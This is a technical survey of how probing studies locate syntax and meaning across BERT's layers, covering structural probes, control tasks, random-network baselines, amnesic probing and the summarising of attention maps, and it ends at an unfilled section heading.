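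Suppose B sends "bush" to (0, 0), "dry" to (1, 0) and "burned" to (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. Squaring makes larger trees easier to fit. If a verb has three dependents, each is 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the other dependents. No three points can satisfy this with ordinary distances, because each pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb. With squared distances, the dependents can lie one unit from the verb in three directions at right angles to each other. Hewitt and Manning report that the squared version consistently worked better in practice.

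They built a tree for each sentence by linking its words so that the total predicted distance was smallest, then counted the share of links that matched the human annotation. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9% right on their newspaper text, since neighbours often depend on each other. Their best baseline, which ran word vectors through an untrained network, reached 59.8%. BERT-base reached 79.8% at layer 7, and BERT-large 82.5% at layer 15. A second probe, which estimated each word's depth in the tree, correctly identified the top word in 88.0% of sentences at layer 7 of BERT-base.

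Rogers and colleagues report that this method works best on layers 6 to 9 in BERT-base and 14 to 19 in BERT-large. Those layers are about 50–75% and 58–79% of the way up, so "middle" here means the middle and somewhat above it.

Accuracy stopped improving once the matrix B produced vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the originals. BERT therefore apparently encodes tree distance in a small part of the space. A cosine over all 768 numbers could change very little when the tree changes, or change a lot when the tree stays the same.

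A separate experiment by Jawahar and colleagues gives some support for a shift from word order to tree structure. They tried to reconstruct the [CLS] vector from word vectors combined with each word's position, either in the sentence or in a syntax tree. Sentence positions did at least as well as tree positions up to layer 4, but tree positions gave the closest match from layer 5 on. The advantage was slight. At layer 7, the average squared error was 0.0179 for tree positions and 0.0201 for sentence positions counted from the left. Rogers and colleagues also cite work in which, from around layer 4, probes recovered word order less well and sentence hierarchy better.

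*Derivational Probing* (2025) tested which parts of the syntax tree appear first. It combined the structural probe with the expected layer, training each probe on a mix of layers 0 to ℓ and tracking the share of correct links. It used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, parsed by software. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small structures are the phrases "The concert" and "a major stir", and the large structure links the verb to the heads of those phrases.

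In both sizes of BERT, and in all four sentence types tested, the large structure had the highest expected layer. Phrases appeared first, and the whole clause appeared later. This helps reconcile some of the earlier results, because results on syntax can peak at different depths depending on whether a study tests short phrases or whole clauses. In GPT-2, small and large structures appeared at about the same depth.

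The study also linked mistakes in agreement to the layer where the large structure formed. When BERT-base preferred the wrong verb form, the structure tended to have formed too early. In BERT-large, it tended to have formed too late. The study suggests that a certain range of layers is best for putting the clause together. But BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 sentences wrong and BERT-large only 17, and the timing was off in opposite directions in the two models, so the idea needs a larger test.

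### How much of syntax is in the middle

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles, 56 of which reported where probes detected syntax best. The most common answer was the middle layers, though the studies typically described the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive". Graichen and colleagues also found the line between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective, so the studies agree less closely than they appear to.

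Of 147 probing studies in the review, 85% recovered syntactic information, although positive results may be more likely to be published. Success varied little between kinds of syntax. But when researchers tested models' behavior, the models did clearly better on agreement than on argument structure and constructions. If probes succeed about equally on things that models handle well and things they handle badly, a high probing score is weak evidence of how well a model uses the information it encodes.

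Structural probes may also rely on heuristic or statistical cues rather than abstract syntax, a possibility raised in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). Proximity is one such cue, and linking neighbouring words scores 48.9%, about 31 percentage points below BERT-base. The attractor results help test whether probes rely on proximity, because it gives the wrong answer in those sentences.

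A more basic problem is that the middle layers may be good at nearly everything. Rogers and colleagues report that these layers performed best overall in one large comparison of tasks and transferred best to new ones. If so, a peak for syntax at layer 7 would be weak evidence that the layer specializes in syntax. Some of Jawahar and colleagues' semantic tasks also peak at layers 6 and 7, which suggests that the strength of these layers is general.

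Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both 2019 studies and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of layers. Their probe, GridLoc, took account of token position, training round and random seed as well as layer. They found stronger regularities than with depth alone, and argued that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. Their choice of variables addresses a gap in the earlier evidence, because Jawahar and colleagues gave one accuracy per layer with no measure of spread, so a reader can't tell whether a probe retrained with another seed would still peak at layer 7 rather than 9. Graichen and colleagues likewise favour gradual, overlapping change across layers rather than separate stages.

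A simple probe can usually read sentence structure most easily from the middle layers or slightly above, especially when the structure spans several words. But the evidence doesn't show that those layers specialise in syntax or that other layers lack it.

### Meaning has no clear home at the top

Less evidence supports the claim that meaning sits in the higher layers. Coreference came last in the pipeline order, and Rogers and colleagues cite a study in which relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, were weakest in the early layers and grew stronger towards the top. The evidence against the claim includes the proto-roles and relations spread over the whole network, the sentence tasks that peak in the middle, and the metaphor detector of Mao and colleagues, which did best at layer 10 of 24. Rogers and colleagues argue that the spread is unsurprising because meaning runs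 through all of language.

BERT's vectors may also contain less information about meaning than about syntax. In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) compared how much BERT encodes of two kinds of graph for the same kind of text. These were the dependency tree and the Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which links the concepts in a sentence and leaves out articles, tense and plurals. They considered accuracy a poor measure, because a trained classifier may be solving the task itself rather than revealing what the vectors contain.

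Instead, they turned each graph into vectors, one per node, and estimated the mutual information between these and BERT's vectors, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Two graphs can contain different amounts of information to begin with, so they scaled the result:

share encoded = (I(BERT; graph) − I(noise; graph)) / (I(graph; graph) − I(noise; graph)).

If the three estimates were 3 for BERT, 0 for noise and 10 for the graph with itself, the share would be 30%. Hou and Sachan found that BERT encodes both graphs to some degree, but the syntactic one more. The comparison is not quite even, because dependency trees match words one to one while AMR needs software to align its concepts with words, and alignment errors could lower the semantic score. The comparison also measures how much of each graph BERT encodes, not in which layers, although a weaker signal makes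 any peak across layers harder to locate.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) made the most direct recent comparison of the two profiles in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer model than BERT. It has 671 billion parameters and, unlike BERT, reads text from left to right. They collected about 2,000 English sentences and matched each with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" was matched with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and with "We can barely see the stars".

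The comparison between the originals and their partners at a given layer uses neighbours rather than cosines. If sentence A's nearest neighbour is sentence B, A's partner should also be close to B's partner. The measure is near 1 when nearest neighbours match across the two sets and 0 when the sets are unrelated.

For sentences with the same grammatical pattern, similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison kept the order of the tokens. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Syntax was thus available before meaning, as the pipeline account predicts, but it didn't fade once meaning was available. Syntax appeared early partly because matching parts of speech is a fairly weak test of it, and many words can be assigned a part of speech before a model has combined them with other words.

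Acevedo and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern to get a direction for syntax, and averaged the vectors of translations into six languages to get a direction for meaning. Then they removed the part of each sentence's vector along one of these directions and tested two probes. One identified the grammatical pattern, and the other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches. The table shows the best score at any layer.

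| What was removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing the syntax direction almost eliminated the first probe's performance and slightly improved the second's. Removing the meaning direction hurt only the paraphrase search. The separation was less clean under the neighbour measure, where removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar, mainly in the middle layers. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can partly separate syntax and meaning within the same layer by using different directions, without having to assign them to different layers.

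The results were similar in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, although in Gemma the rise in meaning came earlier and was followed by a dip. All the sentences had ten words or fewer. The two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers, so much of what the vectors encode remains unexplained. None of these models is BERT, and training to predict the next word could produce a different profile from training to fill in masked words.

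The evidence supports at most a weak ordering in BERT, with some tasks about meaning needing more layers than basic grammar does. It gives no good reason to expect an effect of meaning to peak in layers 9 to 12. If the two vectors for "bush" differ most at layer 7, we can't tell from the depth alone whether they differ in grammar or meaning.

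## Testing whether the layer order belongs to the model

A layer profile depends on the probe and its labels as well as on the model. If a probe for parts of speech peaks at layer 7, BERT may compute parts of speech around that layer. But the probe may have learned the task from its training labels, the information may already have been in the input words, or BERT may not use the information the probe detects. Each possibility has its own test, and some of the tests support the layer order more strongly than others.

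### What the probe learns for itself

Suppose "bush" is a noun in nearly all of a probe's training sentences. A probe that recognises the word from its vector can then answer "noun" without using anything BERT has learned about grammar. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for this called the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "bush" might always be 4 and "dry" always 11. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its number, and probes often did this well.

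Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, and a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%, their selectivities are 5 and 25 points. The simpler probe is therefore better evidence about BERT, despite its lower score on parts of speech. Selectivity can also vary with depth. Words are probably easiest to recognise in the lower layers, where context has changed the vectors least, so raw accuracy may favour those layers for any property that depends mostly on the word itself.

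Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that linear probes tend to be highly selective, which is some reassurance about Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a single matrix. Tenney and colleagues found their pipeline order with larger probes that used a two-layer classifier. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) replaced that classifier with a direct projection onto the labels and applied the simpler probe to multilingual BERT. Basic word-level tasks still drew on earlier layers than the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so at least the broad order doesn't depend on a powerful probe.

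### Different labels, different profile

Kuznetsov and Gurevych mainly wanted to know whether the annotation scheme affects the profile. They compared three schemes for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "Mary bought a book", PropBank gives Mary a numbered role, Arg0. VerbNet uses about 30 general roles and would make her the Agent, while FrameNet ties its roles to the type of situation and would make her the Buyer. The English text was the same for all three schemes, but the probes chose among 5 labels for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet.

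Each probe learned one set of mixing weights for the verb's vectors and another for the participant's. For participants, the probes for all three schemes relied mostly on the layers that were also useful for grammatical relations. For verbs, the PropBank probe again relied on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers that help identify the word itself. Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain that VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by sense or behaviour before assigning roles, so the probe needs information that identifies the verb.

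The probes all used the same vectors from one frozen model, so the shift must come from the labels. The shift also contradicts the usual account of depth, because probes for the schemes closer to meaning relied on lower layers. PropBank, which Tenney and colleagues used, is the closest of the three schemes to syntax, which may partly explain why semantic roles followed syntax so neatly in their results.

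Two sets of labels can give different layer profiles even when they share a scheme's name. German PropBank labels gave a profile for verbs more like those of VerbNet and FrameNet. These labels came from a corpus first annotated in the style of FrameNet, and their numbering is consistent within each type of situation. That history is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the German data were also much smaller.

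### Syntax with invented words

A selective probe could still infer syntax from meaning. In "The dog chased the ball", anyone who knows what dogs, balls and chasing are can guess most of the links between the words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed much of this help by using "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took English sentences with annotated syntax trees and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with plausible invented words, wherever an invented word of the same grammatical form was available. They kept the trees and function words such as "the". A probe trained on ordinary sentences should score the same on both versions if it relies only on syntax.

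They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) with two probes. The first learns to build the correct tree directly. Its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used context-free word vectors and word positions.

The second was the structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%. The baseline ignored the words and returned a tree made of the most common links for a sentence of the given length. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a baseline that linked each word to the next.

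Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes had trained only on ordinary sentences, where cues from meaning are useful, and a probe trained on nonsense might have done better. The invented words probably also reach BERT as unfamiliar strings of word pieces, which could make the vectors less informative. The test used only the best layer for each model, so it doesn't show whether meaning helps syntax probes more in the middle layers than elsewhere. Still, syntax scores from ordinary sentences, including those in most published layer profiles, partly measure meaning.

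Structural probes also become less accurate over longer distances. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports tests at layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer models, on both ordinary sentences and sentences built for the purpose. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a depth of ten links in the tree, the trained probe did about as well as raw distances between the vectors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, though less so in BERT than in the models that read from left to right.

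The predictability of the words made little difference. This is compatible with the drop on Jabberwocky sentences, because even an unexpected real word has a vector that the model learned in training, while an invented word doesn't. Part of the difficulty with long links may come from the probe's training data, which consist mostly of links between neighbours, but the models may also encode long links less faithfully. Either way, a profile averaged over all links mostly reflects the short ones.

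### Comparing BERT with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. If a method finds something in a network that has learned nothing, the same finding in a trained network needs a stricter test.

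The test keeps the architecture and replaces the weights with random numbers. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each of B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The experiments on BERT-base used 100 randomised networks. If three of them matched the trained model at some layer, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

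For parts of speech, the probe used the vector of each token in 500 sentences. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. Their advantage over the randomised networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label. For sentiment, the probe used the average of all the token vectors in a sentence to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the randomised networks.

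The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the residual connections carry much of that vector upwards. A probe can learn from labelled examples that one random vector usually goes with "noun" and another with "verb". The average vector of a film review also depends on whether the review contains "terrible" or "wonderful", whatever the weights are. A trained layer could therefore give excellent scores and still fail the test because random layers do almost as well.

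A further experiment tested how much information survives random layers. It used Pythia-160m, a small model that reads from left to right, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time only the layers had random weights, while the input vectors kept their training. A probe on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe after all the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network.

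The useful quantity is therefore the gap between a trained layer and a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which kind of randomised network a study used, since each kind tests something different. Randomising the whole network tests for any effect of training, while keeping the trained input vectors and randomising the rest tests what the layers add. Hewitt and Manning already used an untrained baseline for syntax trees, and training accounts for about 20 points of their probe's score at layer 7 of BERT-base.

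On sentiment, BERT's advantage grew towards the later layers. This fits the idea that later layers handle meaning, but the support is weak because the differences were not statistically significant. With 1,000 sentences, the test could also have missed a modest real advantage.

### Separating syntax from word identity

Random networks show what a probe can get from the input, but they don't separate two properties that go together in a trained model, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting a word's vector in BERT-base from known features of the word. The probe uses ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients.

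The lexical features were a 100-number vector for the word that doesn't depend on context. The syntactic features included part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the syntax tree. The score was the share of variance in BERT's vectors that the features left unexplained. The contribution of syntax is the rise in this share when the regression is refitted without the syntactic features. For example, if the share rose from 50% to 54% without the syntactic features and to 62% without the lexical ones, syntax would contribute 4 points and the lexical features 12. These figures exclude variance that either set could explain on its own.

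Both sets made a separate contribution, and the lexical one was larger throughout the network. BERT's vectors therefore contain syntactic information that the word alone doesn't explain. It is less certain that the lexical information matters more, because a set with more numbers can explain more variance. In a check on a speech model, cutting the lexical vector from 100 numbers to 25 removed about 43% of its contribution. The syntactic set also included the word's position and the sentence's length, so some of its contribution may have little to do with grammar.

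In speech models, Shen and colleagues also found that a feature can be easy to read from a vector while explaining very little of the vector's variance, so a cosine over the whole vector could miss it. But like other probes, the encoding probe finds associations, so it can't show that BERT relies on a feature when it predicts a word.

### Removing a property and predicting words

Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting a property from the vectors and checking whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues began with a linear probe. In the simplest case, such a probe looks for a property along a single direction w, a vector of length 1. To remove the property from a vector v, one subtracts the part of v that lies along w:

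v′ = v − (w · v)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so v′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of v′ with w is 0, so this probe can no longer get any information from the vector. Another probe might find the same property in a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until the latest probe was barely more accurate than guessing the most common label.

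Removing directions from a vector damages it whatever those directions encode, so the control removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer of BERT-base with all the words visible in the input. In this setting, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly because it can mostly copy them.

| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words predicted after removal (%) | Words predicted after random removal (%) |
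|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than random removal. The figure for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them deleted nearly the whole vector, and random deletion was almost as harmful. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word prediction. However, six properties are few for a correlation, and the losses also depend on how many directions each removal deleted.

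The method may delete other information along with the target. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels alongside the reduced vectors and retrained the output step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the labels could replace most of the lost information. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%.

### The order changes with masking

To build the layer profile, Elazar and colleagues removed a property at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured word prediction at the end. They did this both with the word visible and with it masked. The loss at each layer is the difference in word prediction between removing random directions and removing the property.

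With visible words, the losses for parts of speech (the version with 12 types) and named entities both peaked at layer 11, at 41.0 and 31.1 points. Elazar and colleagues think the late peak for entities fits the pipeline order reasonably well, but the late peak for parts of speech contradicts it, because the pipeline puts them first. A standard probe could identify parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer.

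With masked words, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Removing entity information did the most harm at layer 4, phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. This looks more like the pipeline order, except that entities, which are a matter of meaning, come before phrase boundaries. A probe could read a masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, long after the first peak in its importance. The layer where a property is easiest to read can therefore be far from the layer where removing it does the most harm.

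There are reasons to use either condition. Masking the words is closer to how BERT was trained, but most probing studies, including the pipeline study, leave them visible. The sizes of the losses cannot be compared between the two conditions because the number of directions removed differed.

The peak at layer 11 may also reflect how few layers remain to repair the damage. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers could recover most of the information, with accuracy only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. After removal in the upper half of the network, the shortfall was 16.6 to 46.4 points. Nine layers can rebuild the property after removal at layer 3, but only one can after removal at layer 11. So a small loss at a low layer doesn't prove that the layer's information was unimportant. Later layers can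 rebuild the property partly because the projection removes only what a linear probe can read, and they may still recover the rest.

Parts of speech also matter much more for some words than for others. When words were masked, removing part-of-speech information from the last layer cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Many of the new errors put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". The overall drop in accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much part-of-speech information matters there for a noun like "bush".

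### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If syntax probes measured knowledge that models use, models with better probe scores should usually do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including BERT's relatives RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa but not BERT itself. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

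Syntax probe scores usually peaked in the middle layers, so that part of the profile is common well beyond BERT. But even the score from each model's best layer barely predicted its result on BLiMP. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP results between models (adjusted R² = 0.049), and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Scores from a probe that had to find the word each word depends on explained none of the variation.

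Of the 13 grammatical topics, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to gave a significant result. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this result because a control probe, trained on distances between context-free word vectors, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms for no obvious reason. With this many comparisons, a few odd correlations are likely.

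They also checked, in individual sentences, whether the probe found the link that the test depends on, using two hard sets on subject-verb agreement and two on questions and similar structures. In three of the four sets, most models had a mismatch in roughly 40–60% of cases, about what one would expect from coin tosses. A mismatch means that the probe found the link but the model failed the pair, or that the probe missed the link but the model passed.

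The models all do fairly well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe score to explain, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The study also didn't remove anything from the models, so it can't rule out that they use the structure a probe finds. Its results do show that a probe score shouldn't be read as a measure of how good a model is at grammar.

### How much of the order survives

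The syntax peak in or near the middle layers holds up best under these tests. Middle layers beat randomised networks on parts of speech, training the model raises the structural probe's score by about 20 points, and similar peaks appear across many models. The peak shows where a simple probe can most easily read grammar that the model learned in training, with some help from meaning and a bias towards short links.

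The evidence for an order from syntax to meaning is weaker. Changing the role labels shifted the profile even though the vectors stayed the same, and no layer reliably outperformed random weights on sentiment. In the removal experiments, the order differed between visible and masked words. These results support the doubts Niu, Lu and Penn had about a pipeline, using interventions rather than another kind of probe.

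Before claiming that BERT processes a phrase's syntax at a particular layer, a researcher needs to change something at that layer and see an effect, for instance by removing a property from the vectors or blocking attention between particular words. Researchers who leave "bush" visible also can't base their expectations about depth on experiments that masked the word.

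## Summarising attention layer by layer

For each sentence, BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices, one for every head in every layer. If the sentence has eight tokens, each matrix contains 64 weights, for a total of 9,216. To plot attention against depth, a researcher has to reduce each layer's matrices to one number. The choice of summary matters because some summaries rise and fall across layers for reasons unrelated to the phrase under study.

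### From 144 matrices to one curve

The usual first step is to average the 12 heads of a layer, weight by weight, which gives one matrix per layer whose rows still sum to 1. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns, so averaging them loses less information than it otherwise would. It can still hide a head with an unusual pattern. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.6 and the other eleven give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.07, about what the word would get if attention were spread evenly over a sentence of 15 tokens.

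From the averaged matrix, a researcher can take several kinds of summary:

- Incoming attention is the mean or the sum of a word's column.
- Outgoing attention to chosen words is a part of the word's row, such as the share that "bush" gives to "beat".
- Attention within a phrase is the average weight that its words give one another. For "beat around the bush", this covers 12 weights if each word's attention to itself is left out.
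- Entropy measures how evenly a row spreads its attention: H = −Σ a ln a, where the a's are the weights in the row.

The row for "bush" in the three-token example (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) has an entropy of 0.83. The minimum is 0, when one token gets all the attention, and the maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10. Clark and colleagues found very broad heads mainly in the lower layers, where some typically gave at most 10% of their attention to any single word. In the last layer, the row for [CLS] had an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. This breadth makes sense because BERT used the [CLS] vector to predict whether one stretch of text followed another.

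Entropy depends on whether it is computed before or after averaging the heads. Two heads that each give all their attention to a single token both have an entropy of 0. If those tokens are different, the averaged row has an entropy of 0.69, which makes attention look spread out even though each head attends to only one token.

Attention rollout combines attention across layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as the product of one matrix per layer, (A + I)/2, where A is the layer's attention matrix and I, the identity matrix, represents the residual connection. This average assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that other tokens contribute only 18.8% on average in BERT-base.

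Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* that rollout also tends to produce the same map for every text, with nearly all the attention on a few unimportant tokens. They trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from a language model it had not seen. For ELECTRA-base, the classifier was right 13.6% of the time with rollout maps and 95.2% with a plain average of all the layers' matrices.

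### Heat maps and line drawings

A heat map shows the whole matrix, with a colour for each weight. If the rows are the tokens being updated, a bright vertical stripe marks a token that nearly all the others attend to. A bright diagonal means tokens attend to themselves, and a line just beside it means they attend to a neighbour. The visualisation tool BertViz instead draws lines between the tokens, with stronger lines for larger weights. Both displays help readers spot patterns, but plotting software often scales a heat map's colours to its largest weight, so the same shade can stand for 0.9 in one layer and 0.2 in the next.

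In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) tried reading such displays on tasks with a known solution method. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nested expressions like "MAX 3 (MIN 5 6) 8", whose answer is 8. In layers 1 to 4, tokens attended to their neighbours. In layers 5 and 6, most numbers attended to the operator of their own bracket, and from layer 7 on, much of the attention went to the right answer.

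The same approach failed on tic-tac-toe. BERT learned to name the winner with 100% accuracy, but its attention maps did not reveal the two-dimensional patterns that decide the game. A model can therefore solve a task without its attention maps showing how. Ballout and colleagues also consider attention maps for ordinary language harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what the right steps would look like.

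### The background pattern

The most visible pattern in BERT's attention is a focus on special tokens and punctuation, which has little to do with a sentence's content. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found that heads in early layers often attended to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in late layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received more than half of all attention. Most of the passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would have given [SEP] about 1.6%.

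Clark and colleagues suspect that attention to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. In a head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. More than 90% of the attention from [SEP] tokens went to [SEP] tokens, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they collect information about the whole text, since they would then attend broadly. Clark and colleagues also estimated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's word predictions. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to [SEP] had very little effect.

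This background can change the shape of a word's attention curve by itself. Suppose that [SEP] receives 1/12 of the attention at layer 3 of a 12-token sentence, and half of it at layer 8. The average weight on the other 11 tokens then falls from 0.083 to 0.045. A dip in attention to "bush" in the middle layers therefore means little unless it is deeper than the dip for other words.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, confirmed this pattern for the early and last layers on 128-token texts. The most common target was [CLS] in the early layers, and in the last layers the attention maps had tall columns on full stops and commas. They describe attention in the middle layers as concentrated along the diagonal, whereas Clark and colleagues found that most heads gave little attention to the current token. Halevi and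 colleagues illustrate their finding with maps rather than shares of attention, so it is hard to tell how far the two results conflict.

They also added up the attention maps of many texts, and the sum showed mainly the diagonal and the lines beside it. The diagonal is in the same place in every map, but the column for a full stop moves with its position in the text, so it becomes faint in the sum. Averaging maps position by position can therefore hide the strongest pattern in each one. Collecting the weights for a particular word, wherever it occurs, avoids this problem.

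The heads' outputs showed different patterns from their attention weights. Halevi and colleagues took the dot product of every pair of output vectors within a head. High values were scattered across the text in the early layers, lay between close neighbours in the middle layers, and spread over whole sentences in the last ones. In the last layer, nearly all heads had similar attention maps, with columns on punctuation, but their outputs grouped different tokens. One head linked repeated words across the entire text.

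Two heads can therefore look alike in a heat map but change the vectors in different ways. The grouping by sentence is less certain because nearby tokens usually belong to the same sentence, and Halevi and colleagues compared the share of same-sentence pairs with chance rather than with other pairs at the same distance. Dot products also grow with vector length, so a few long vectors can dominate.

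### Removing the background

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, describe a filter that removes special tokens and punctuation from a row of attention weights and rescales the rest:

a*ⱼ = aⱼmⱼ / Σₖ aₖmₖ,

where m is 1 for ordinary words and 0 for everything else. They developed it for a translation model, but the calculation also works for BERT. BertViz does not include such a filter. Ballout and colleagues used a similar one that removed only the special tokens.

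Filtering can hide real differences between layers. Suppose that in one layer 0.70 of the attention from "bush" goes to [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop, and 0.12 goes to "beat". Filtering out those three tokens and rescaling the rest raises the weight on "beat" to 0.12/0.30, or 0.40. If the three tokens take 0.95 in another layer and "beat" gets 0.02, the filtered weight is 0.02/0.05, which is also 0.40. The filtered curve is flat even though the original weight fell to a sixth. Plotting the share of attention removed by the filter next to the filtered curve would reveal this.

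Researchers can also remove the background with a control sentence of the same length and punctuation. "Don't walk around the bush" should have much the same attention to special tokens as the idiom, so subtracting one curve from the other at each layer cancels most of the background.

### The effect of sentence length

Length needs a correction of its own. Every row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so the weights in a sentence of n tokens add up to n. The matrix has n² cells, and the average weight is

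n / n² = 1/n.

If a researcher measures a word's incoming attention as the mean of its column, the average across all the words in a sentence is 1 divided by the number of tokens. That is 0.125 in an 8-token sentence and 0.083 in a 12-token one. If the idioms in a study had 8 tokens and the literal sentences had 12, words in the idioms would receive 50% more attention on average just because of the difference in length.

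Multiplying the column mean by n, or summing the column instead, removes the effect of length, because column sums average 1 at any length. The sum that Liu and Wu used leaves out the attention a word gives itself, so it averages slightly less than 1, but it is far less sensitive to length than a mean. Maximum entropy also grows with length. It equals ln n, which is 2.08 for 8 tokens and 2.48 for 12, so a fair comparison divides entropy by ln n.

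Special tokens complicate the correction. Suppose [CLS], [SEP] and a full stop together take 60% of the attention in both sentences. The five words in the short sentence share the remaining 40%, an average of 0.08 each, and the nine words in the long one average 0.044 each. Multiplying by the sentences' token counts, 8 and 12, gives 0.64 and 0.53, so a gap remains. If the researcher instead filters out the three tokens, rescales the remaining attention to sum to 1, and multiplies by the number of words left, both averages are 1.

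### Incoming and outgoing attention

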